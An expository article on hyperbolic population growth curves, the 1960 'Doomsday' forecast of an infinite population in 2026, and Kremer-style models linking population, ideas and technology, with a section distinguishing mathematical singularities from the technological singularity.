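# Population, Education and Technological Progress: Can Hyperbolic Growth Curves Forecast a Singularity?

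## What is hyperbolic growth, and what has population to do with technology?

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises with its size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For most of recorded history, the world's population roughly followed such a curve. Some writers treat the curve as a record of technological progress and extend it to estimate when technology will advance too fast for anyone to foresee or control.

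Whether that makes sense depends on where technology comes from, and economists disagree about this. Geruso and Spears, who worry about a shrinking population, argue that fewer people will mean fewer contributors to knowledge. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025) in *The Arguments for More (or Fewer) People*, replied that a large population does not produce these contributors in today's world, where hundreds of millions of children, particularly girls in poor countries, miss the chance to become one. *There is no 'optimal' population size* (Umapathi and Gailey, 2025) likewise puts people's abilities, health and productivity ahead of their number. Any forecast depends on which view is right. If the number of people drives technology, slowing population growth means slowing progress, but if education and scientific capacity drive it, progress can continue or even speed up for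 as long as more people enter research and are better educated when they do.

### Constant doublings and shrinking doublings

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and therefore a fixed doubling time. A population that grows by 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years, whatever its size. Exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a population, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, taking up a point from the 1960 paper that forecast an infinite population for 2026. If two halves of a country each grow by 1 percent, the country grows by 1 percent, even if the halves have no contact. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. A larger population has more of these interactions, so its size affects its growth rate.

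One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dN/dt = aN^(1+B)

Here N is the size of the population, t is time and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, aN^B. The feedback exponent B determines how strongly population size raises the growth rate. When B is zero, the growth rate is a constant, a, and growth is exponential. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate when B is 1 and multiplies it by about 1.4 when B is one half.

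The case B = 1 takes three lines to solve. Move everything that contains N to one side, then integrate from a starting size N₀ at time zero:

dN/dt = aN²

dN/N² = a dt

1/N = 1/N₀ − at

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(aN₀). Call that moment t₀, the singularity date, and write C for 1/a. The solution becomes

N = C/(t₀ − t)

As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The third line also gives a simple test for data. A plot of 1/N against time turns a hyperbola of this kind into a straight line that falls to zero at t₀, while an exponential curve becomes one that flattens out and never reaches zero.

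A hypothetical country starts with one million people and takes 100 years to double its population, then 50 years to double it again, then 25, and so on. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many fit into 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 years. The last column shows a second country that starts with the same population and growth rate, 0.5 percent a year, but keeps that rate constant.

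| Year | Hyperbolic population (millions) | Its growth rate at that moment | Exponential population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2 | 1% | 1.65 |
| 150 | 4 | 2% | 2.12 |
| 175 | 8 | 4% | 2.40 |
| 187.5 | 16 | 8% | 2.55 |
| 200 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

For a century and a half, the two countries would be hard to tell apart without good records. Most of the difference appears in the last few decades.

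N also reaches infinity in a finite time for other positive values of B, but the date changes. Smith and Moore, in teaching material on the Mathematical Association of America's website, lead students through the general solution, which in the notation used here is N = [aB(t₀ − t)]^(−1/B). Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, N reaches infinity after about 341 years when B is 0.5 and nearly 1,500 years when B is 0.1, compared with 200 years when B is 1. As B approaches zero, the date moves further into the future without limit, and when B is zero there is no such date.

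The time left before the singularity equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 2 percent growth, 50 years remain if B = 1, and 100 years remain if B = 0.5. Two forecasters who agree on the current growth rate can therefore disagree by decades because they have estimated B differently. The date also depends on the initial population, which is why the physicists Johansen and Sornette call such a singularity "movable" in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. If the invented country had begun with two million people under the same law, it would have had 100 years left instead of 200.

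Not every accelerating curve has a singularity date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of machines that help to build better machines, gives a counterexample. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size rather than with a power of it, the curve eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. A history of rising growth rates is therefore not enough to establish a singularity date. The forecaster must also assume that the feedback from size to growth has a mathematical form that produces a singularity, and that it keeps that form.

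That assumption is weakest near the singularity date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a broader growth equation by assuming that the feedback is still weak and dropping all but the first term. Near that date, the population is very large and the feedback is strong, so the approximation fails in the part of the curve that attracts attention.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

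A singularity date is a property of an equation, whereas the technological singularity is a hypothetical period in history. The best-known version of the technological singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

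The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and held that superhuman intelligence is its essence. In an earlier passage, reproduced by Singularity Weblog, he likened the transition to the centre of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see into. He was describing the limits of prediction, not a growth curve that reaches infinity. He even called the runaway "exponential", which in the strict sense would rule out a singularity date.

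The two ideas are still easy to confuse. They share a word, and both rest on feedback, with people producing the conditions for more people in one case and machines producing better machines in the other. Their predicted dates also overlap. Vinge, reasoning largely from trends in computer hardware, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that happens to include the date from the 1960 population forecast. In some models the two ideas coincide. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts one by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines take over doubling computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, machines running at twice the speed need one year for the next, then half a year, and the series ends after four years.

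Yet a mathematical singularity and a technological one can each occur without the other. A population equation has no term for machines, so it could give a singularity date even for a world of farmers. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and overtakes a fixed human level, which could transform the world without any acceleration. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature, and only one involves progress that becomes infinite in finite time, a view that few if any writers find plausible.

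Because of this confusion, some readers take a date from a fitted curve as the date of an event. Others, as Sandberg notes, assume that the technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity and dismiss it as physically impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone who uses equations that reach infinity in finite time expects the infinity to arrive. They expect the equation to stop describing the world before then, and hope that it describes a useful period first. According to the 2011 blog post *singularity as phase transition*, such finite-time models had made virtually no impression on people who thought about a technological singularity.

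### From people to ideas and back

Population matters to technology because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use does not use them up. Most goods are rival. When one person uses a computer, another person needs a second computer. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Someone has to write the code once, and then a million workers can run it at the same time. Geruso and Spears make the same point with white LED lighting, which a team of researchers in Japan made possible and people everywhere now use.

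Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A country with twice as many people needs twice as many computers to equip them equally well, but it does not need to invent the computer twice. If each person has some chance of inventing something useful, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them. But more people must also share the same limited natural resources. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) weighs both effects in the same model.

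For most of history, population growth absorbed nearly all the gain from better technology. In a Malthusian economy, a better plough yields more grain, more children survive, and the growing population divides the land into smaller shares until income per head falls back to near subsistence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state the hypothesis that better technology in the pre-industrial era eventually produced a larger population, but not a significantly richer one. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, starts from the observation that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years while technology improved and population grew greatly.

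Population is a tempting gauge of technology if everyone lives near subsistence. The number of people is then roughly total output divided by what one person needs, so population grows with output. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines this with the nonrivalry of ideas to explain why population growth accelerated.

The link between technology and population growth weakened with the demographic transition, in which societies move from high birth and death rates to low ones, and richer societies come to have fewer children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes how new knowledge about growing wheat or raising sheep once turned mainly into more people, whereas over the last century or so women in most of the world have had fewer children while material living standards have risen for many. *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous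 R&D in Economic Growth* (Yi and Zhou, 2025) offers one explanation, which involves schooling. In its model, parents choose both how many children to have and how much to invest in each, and technological progress affects that choice by changing what skilled work earns relative to unskilled work. An advance in technology may then appear in the records as longer schooling, without any increase in population.

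Economists call people's skills and knowledge "human capital". Schooling, training and health all raise it, and it helps people use inventions as well as make them. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because its human capital and institutions let it use technology from elsewhere, not because Belgians invented most of what they use. The size of a country's population is therefore a poor guide to the technology available to it.

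What matters for new ideas is research effort, which has three factors:

research effort = headcount × share of people doing research × average effectiveness of each researcher

Because the factors multiply, their percentage growth rates approximately add. If population stands still while the share of people in research grows by 2 percent a year and each researcher becomes 1 percent more effective, research effort grows by about 3 percent a year, and a forecast based only on population misses this growth. If population instead grows by 1 percent while effectiveness falls by 1 percent, research effort stays roughly constant, and the same forecast overestimates progress. The Center for Global Development's *ultimate resource peaking* reports that innovation per researcher appears to be dropping as researchers age and take longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. Population is a good proxy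 for research effort only where the product of the other two factors stays roughly constant. Unlike population, the share of people in research has a ceiling of 100 percent, so a rising share can drive growth for a long time but not forever.

### Why technology has no single measure

Comparing a population curve with a technology curve requires numbers for technology, which are much harder to obtain than population numbers. Kremer defines the level of technology by its effect, as whatever multiplies output once the model has accounted for people and land. Economists use a similar residual for modern economies, total factor productivity, which is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. But the residual also captures things other than ideas. Jones (2021) points out that productivity in Italy and Spain declined for two decades. The decline is more likely to have come from workers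 and capital ending up in the wrong firms than from a loss of knowledge.

Measuring a single technology directly raises a different problem, because the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

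A similar switch can produce a hyperbola. A workshop might need ten hours to make a shirt and save one hour every decade. The hours per shirt then fall at a steady rate, while the shirts per hour rise from 1/10 to 1/9 to 1/8 and so on, becoming infinite after a hundred years. The singularity comes from measuring the same progress in shirts per hour instead of hours per shirt.

Population at least has a natural unit, the person, though demographers may disagree about how many people were alive in 5000 BCE.

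## What did the 1960 population curve predict, and what happened?

The best-known hyperbolic forecast appeared in *Science* in November 1960. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a single curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, was also a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

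### The argument and the equation

A population with unlimited food and no dangers grows exponentially. Biologists usually model real populations by letting the growth rate fall as numbers rise, which gives an S-shaped logistic curve that eventually levels off. This curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted it for creatures that can only compete with one another, but they argued that people can communicate and therefore form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at finding food and avoiding danger, so the growth rate could rise with the population, N. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), so the feedback exponent B is 1/k.

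The paper offers little direct evidence for this mechanism beyond the growth of cities and mass communication. Its test is whether the resulting curve fits. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, from sources such as encyclopaedias, almanacs and United Nations bulletins. They threw out any that seemed to copy another and, according to a note in the paper, left the year 1958 out of the calculation. The best fit was

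N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the calendar year. The exponent 0.990 makes B about 1.01, almost exactly the case B = 1, in which each doubling takes half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of one half, but its own formula gives 0.50.) The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues emphasized how stable the predicted date was. They calculated that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins show how closely the data fix the date if the equation is right, but they don't show that the equation will continue to hold. Von Foerster and colleagues also found that it fails in the distant past. Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one person about 200 billion years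 ago, long before astronomers' estimates of the beginning of the universe. They explained that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning so far back.

The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032. The central value falls in mid-November. The New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the centre of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to an article in *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). November 13 was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

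The paper also made a more serious claim about technology. Actual population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so its authors concluded that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, or had always produced enough people to master the technology. They called this the principle of "adequate technology" and expected it to hold for at least three more generations, which meant people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. This reasoning uses a smooth population curve as evidence about technology, but the paper doesn't measure technology separately.

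### Projection or forecast?

The paper provoked a long exchange in *Science*, which Umpleby lists by date in *Papers on World Population*. The two sides disagreed partly about what a population model should contain. Demographers used fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists also included people's ability to communicate and thereby expand their resources. The demographer Ansley Coale was one of the critics who wrote to the journal in 1961, and the authors answered him in the same issue.

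One biological objection was that the population's doubling time could not fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit rules out an infinite population, but it barely constrains the decades before, because under the 1960 formula the doubling time does not fall to nine months until the spring of 2025. To show that the curve would be wrong in 1980 or 2000, a critic needed a reason to expect lower birth rates or higher death rates by then.

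In 1962, Harold Dorn, a public health expert, expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as Slashdot quotes him. The authors replied that April in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection describes what would happen if certain trends continued, whereas a forecast states what will happen. The original paper's subtitle is a projection, since it makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. But the text also includes the line "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is worded as a forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the conditions, among them that humanity would avoid nuclear war, cooperate worldwide and develop an unlimited food supply.

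The paper's tone made the argument over it harder to follow, even for von Foerster. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reports from von Foerster's archive that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply just before it went to print.

### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

Dorn's own prediction was inaccurate for thirty years. The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years remaining until 2026.87, raised to the power 0.990. For 2000, 26.87 years remain, which raised to that power is 26.0, so the formula gives a population of 6.9 billion. The recorded figures below are the United Nations' current estimates.

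| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1% too high |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

By 2020 the curve is so steep that reading it in July instead of January adds another two billion people.

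In July 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?", the world had nearly half a billion more people than the formula predicted. Population was still about 8 percent above the curve in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published a letter titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the singularity date. Population fell below the curve at about that time. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula was relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also describes it as right until the 1990s.

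On the 1960 curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so it rises from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 1.9 percent in 1975 and 3 percent in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, then declined, and from the mid-1970s it was below the curve's. Population stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years because of its faster growth earlier. In 1994 the formula gave the right population, but its growth rate was about twice the true one.

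Population totals are therefore slow to show that hyperbolic growth has ended. A reader of Umpleby's letter in 1987 could reasonably have thought that the equation's predictions were too low, although the feedback it was based on had stopped working more than a decade earlier.

### A later fit with two speeds and a peak

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with far more data, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N against time, which gives a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. The 1960 paper used logarithmic scales, on which a straight line appears only after someone has chosen the right singularity date. Yakovenko's line bends sharply downwards around 1700.

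His equation adds an exponential term to the hyperbolic one:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

When population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. The second term becomes larger once N exceeds C/T. For the period before 1700, Yakovenko found T = 2,800 years and C/T = 390 million people. With these values, population roughly tripled every three thousand years until about 3000 BCE, and growth gradually accelerated after that. The curve also has a singularity, in the year 3130. If population had kept following it, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

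Around 1693, with some 580 million people alive, the number added each year roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko's fit to the data from 1700 to 2000 alone gives a steeper curve, with T = 593 years, C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and a singularity date of 2030. That date is well within the error of the 1960 estimate, but the fit makes an important correction to the work of von Foerster and colleagues, who had treated two millennia as a single process.

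Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in a nearly straight line with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This is good evidence that the extra carbon dioxide came from human activity, but weaker evidence that fossil fuels caused the population growth, since more people also burn more fuel. He assumes that fuel use and population growth each increased the other.

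After 2000, the points on his graph rise above the straight line and avoid zero. To describe this, he changes the hyperbola to

N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Long before the singularity date t₀, the constant τ makes almost no difference, so the formula closely matches the old hyperbola. At t₀ the denominator is τ instead of zero, so population peaks at C/τ and then falls. With τ = 32 years, the peak is 8.23 billion people in 2030.

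Yakovenko expects hyperbolic growth to break down around now because of the human lifespan. On his hyperbola, the growth time (the inverse of the growth rate) was 300 years three centuries before the singularity, and it would now be shorter than a lifetime. He argues that population cannot keep changing faster than people live and die, much as scaling laws in physics fail at very small sizes. In his modified formula, the growth time never falls below 64 years. The lifespan is a plausible timescale for the end of hyperbolic growth, but it does not explain why population should then decline instead of growing slowly or staying level.

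The decline comes from the formula, which is symmetrical around the singularity date, t₀, so any population that follows it must peak then and shrink as fast as it grew. The choice of 2030 also depends on the formula. Johansen and Sornette had also tried 2040 and 2050, and Yakovenko agrees that those dates fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well. He rejects them because, with those dates, his way of rounding off the curve cannot match the years after 2000.

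The symmetry implies an implausible fall in population, from 8.23 billion in 2030 to 5.82 billion in 2062, or about 75 million people a year. Around 60 million people die each year now. That number will grow as the world ages, but births would still have to drop almost immediately to a small fraction of today's level.

### Levelling off or falling?

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed a gentler ending in 1996. He rounded off the number of people added each year instead of the population itself:

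dN/dt = C / ((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

On this curve, the annual increase in population peaks at t₀ and then shrinks, while population keeps rising towards a ceiling of πC/τ, twice its size at t₀. Kapitza first expected the peak around 2007 and later revised the date to 2000.

Yakovenko objects that t₀ in this equation is both the date of the greatest annual increase and the date when the earlier hyperbola would have become infinite. No single value can fit both, because the annual increase had already peaked when Kapitza made his revision, while the straight line through the earlier values of 1/N reaches zero in 2030. Yakovenko thinks Kapitza missed the contradiction because he never plotted 1/N.

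This is a sound objection to Kapitza's formula, but it does not rule out a plateau. A less symmetrical curve could have its greatest annual increase decades before the old singularity date and still level off. The data end in 2023, when population was still rising, so they cannot show what happens after the rise.

Yakovenko's predicted peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 already looks too low. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the current United Nations figure as around 8.3 billion, four years before the peak was due. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which gave 8.062 billion people in 2023, and warned that these data may not match the slightly higher United Nations series. But the two series differed by only about 30 million people in 2023, too little to explain the excess.

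The United Nations expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s at a little over 10 billion, though the date is still uncertain. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its forecast earlier, and he considers a delay of a decade or two minor on the scale of human history. He is right on that scale, but a decade or two is as large as the difference between most competing forecasts for the date of an event in this century.

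In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, another pair of physicists, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), fitted the same history with a different equation and got a very different forecast. Their growth rate is proportional to e^(KN), where N is population, so it rises with population when K is positive and falls when K is negative. They found that K changed from positive to negative around 1970, possibly because of better education worldwide. Had K stayed positive, the equation could have produced a singularity as early as 2053. With K negative, the equation matches the trend since 1970 to within 4 percent and predicts no peak. Continued to 2260, it gives 73.9 billion people, which they call clearly unsustainable. If they instead assume that the Earth can support only two billion people and that this limit takes effect today, population halves by 2064.

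Both models fit the recent past closely, but one predicts that population will fall from 2030 and the other that it will multiply for centuries. They can differ this much because the recent past does not determine which equation to use. Yakovenko sees population departing from the hyperbola after 2000, while Zaccone and Trachenko see a change of regime around 1970. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, which fits the earlier date better.

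### The date passes

Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the forecast in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (*Science*, October 2026). Slashdot quotes him calling its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The circumstances of 1960 were exceptional because, as Gibbs describes, medicine, sanitation and better food production had rapidly reduced death rates in many parts of the world while birth rates remained high. Populations grow unusually fast at this stage of the demographic transition, before birth rates also fall, but the 1960 equation extrapolated this temporary growth into a permanent acceleration. Yakovenko's slower curve before 1700 also supports Birchenall, because it implies that even the longer period of hyperbolic growth was exceptional in human history.

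Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thought that Birchenall had missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the 2026 date and expected limits to produce a "people-stat", a regulator that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature steady. In Rocha's reading, the lesson was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. Rocha also recalls that von Foerster wanted humanity to act before finite resources forced it to.

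The 1960 paper supports the second part of this account better than the first. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would reduce the average family to just over two children and the birth rate to about half its level at the time. But von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that such control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and that the gap between births and deaths was still widening. They recommended self-regulation but gave no sign that they expected it soon. Cohen makes the opposite complaint to Gibbs, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, and the paper mentions smaller families only briefly, as a target for the "peoplo-stat".

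The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk, which is about the reduction the paper called for. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too and earlier growth left many people of childbearing age.

A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, had seen how this might happen. She wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 after reading about the paper in *Time*, and MacEachern found her letter. She said that doctors offered women only "half safe" birth control and that the law left them no choice once they were pregnant. If women could have only the children they wanted, she expected overpopulation to be solved soon. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she had said.

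## Why might more people mean faster technological progress?

The 1960 paper attributed accelerating growth to people's ability to form coalitions, but barely explained how a larger coalition improves its members' survival. The economist Simon Kuznets offered a more specific mechanism in the same year. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent because ideas are nonrival, meaning one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. The economist Julian Simon also argued for this mechanism in books published in 1977 and 1981.

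Kuznets also thought that each person becomes more inventive in a larger population. Innovation clusters in cities, where people have closer intellectual contact and can specialize more. If he was right, doubling the population would more than double the number of inventions. Duplicated work has the opposite effect, because two people who solve the same problem separately add only one idea.

In 1965, the economist Ester Boserup proposed another link between population and progress, in which people adopt new techniques when their numbers outgrow what the old ones can feed. A village with spare land can leave its fields fallow for years, and it takes up the harder work of manuring and weeding only when the spare land runs out. On this account, population growth causes progress by creating a need for it, even if the number of inventors makes no difference.

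If Boserup is right, people should put less effort into new techniques as they become richer. Kremer objects that income and the rate of technological change rose together over most of history, and he bases his own model on Kuznets and Simon. But Ronald Lee had already derived accelerating population growth in 1988 by combining Boserup's idea with Malthus's. The shape of the population curve therefore cannot show whether extra people sped up technological progress by having ideas or by running short of food.

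### From land and ideas to a hyperbola

Kremer's model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is population (N in the earlier equations) and T is land. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly output responds to extra people. The amount of land does not change, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by p gives income per head, y:

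y = A p^(α−1)

The exponent is negative, so income per head falls when more people share the same land. If α is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by 59 percent and lowers income per head by 21 percent.

The next assumption is Malthusian. Population grows when income per head is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts at once, so income is always ȳ. Putting ȳ in place of y and solving for p gives the number of people that a given technology supports:

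p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 2/3, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology increases population eightfold. At the old level of technology, eight times as many people on the same land would each have half the income, and doubling technology restores their original income. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. Landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies produce things besides food.

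The last assumption comes from Kuznets and Simon. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

Here g is research productivity per person. Because population varies as a power of technology, its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times technology's growth rate, or three times when α = 2/3. Substituting gp for the growth rate of technology gives

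(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, which von Foerster and colleagues had fitted but not derived. The hyperbola comes from combining the two assumptions. If the growth rate of technology were constant, the Malthusian assumption would give exponential population growth.

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain the result with round numbers. When population rises from 10 million to 100 million, the number of people added each year rises a hundredfold. This is because technology must be able to support ten times as many people, and there are ten times as many potential inventors to improve it. They call the first change a tenfold rise in technology, which is correct only if technology is measured by the number of people it can support. In Kremer's units, with α = 2/3, technology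 has little more than doubled.

### What if research gets harder?

The simple model assumes that the growth rate of technology depends only on the number of people. Kremer relaxes this with a more general idea production function, an equation for the rate at which new ideas appear, which he takes from a 1992 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

The exponent ψ determines how much extra people add to research, and φ determines how much existing technology helps or hinders it. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If φ is below 1, a constant population still adds new ideas, but technology's percentage growth rate falls over time. Combining this equation with the Malthusian one gives a population growth rate proportional to p^B, where

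B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If existing technology doesn't help research at all (φ = 0), and ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, then B = 2/3, which still produces a singularity date. In a Malthusian economy, more technology brings more people, and the extra researchers can more than make up for the greater difficulty of research.

Population data alone cannot establish what caused the growth, because the same formula also gives B = 1 if ψ = 0 and φ = 4. In that case population has no effect on invention, and technology accelerates because each advance makes the next one much easier. Kremer rules this out with modern data. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have made its growth rate eight times as high, which did not happen. He concludes that φ cannot exceed 1, so ψ must be about 1 or more. He acknowledges that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then fallen, but considers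 this implausible because modern research builds on earlier discoveries more systematically than tinkering did.

He also estimates both exponents by assuming that technology now grows by 2 percent a year and population in the leading economies by 1 percent. This gives φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, so doubling the population would multiply research output by about 2.3. For these estimates, he treats population as the only source of growth in research effort.

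A common objection is that India and China had huge populations but low research productivity. Kremer answers that people may do better research when they are richer. If a government encourages births, population grows faster than technology can support it, incomes fall, and total research could fall too. With α = 2/3, total research falls only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The objection has less force over thousands of years, because in the model population grows in response to better technology, without pushing income down.

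### How the acceleration ends

The simple model fails for recent decades, when population growth slowed while technology continued to improve. Kremer therefore drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately. In his full model, population growth rises with income in poor societies, where better living conditions reduce deaths, and falls with income in rich ones. He cites several possible reasons for the fall, including longer education and higher wages, especially for women, which make time spent raising children more costly.

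Income now rises slowly even during the Malthusian period, because population must grow faster to offset faster technological progress, and it does so only if people are somewhat better off. Eventually population growth reaches its maximum. If that maximum is 2 percent a year and α is 2/3, population growth can offset technological growth of up to two thirds of a percent a year. Once technology grows by 1 percent a year, income per head rises by a third of a percent a year even at maximum population growth. Rising income then reduces fertility, which slows population growth and makes income rise even faster.

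In this model, the acceleration therefore causes the demographic transition. If φ = 1 and population settles at a constant size, technology keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. If φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate of technology is ψn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population, so technological growth eventually slows towards zero if population stops growing. Even if φ = 1 and population grows forever, the growth rate of technology is finite at every date, although it rises without limit. Kremer's full model explains why past growth looked hyperbolic, but it has no singularity date.

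### A million years of growth rates

To test the simple model, Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 intervals from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990. The growth rate rose by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with that slope.

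| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Estimated growth rate (% a year) | Growth rate from the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
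| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The agreement is close from 1500 to 1900 and much looser before then, although the earlier errors look small because all the growth rates were small. The Black Death explains the negative rate after 1300. By 1980 growth had fallen below the line, which Kremer attributes to higher incomes. If the slope had held from 1990, when the world had 5.3 billion people, population would have become infinite around 2026. That agrees with the 1960 forecast because both fits describe nearly the same curve.

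Kremer varied the test in several ways. Using only the data after 200 BCE hardly changed the slope. Giving long intervals more weight left it at 0.504 but reduced the share of variation explained to 62 percent. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated the exponent B from the data instead of fixing it, the result ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weights and on whether he included the years after 1960. He advised readers to treat these estimates with caution.

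A positive slope does not prove that extra people caused faster progress, because any series in which population and its growth rate both rise will have one. The alternative with φ = 4 would also give the same slope. Kremer therefore looked for places with different populations and no contact with one another.

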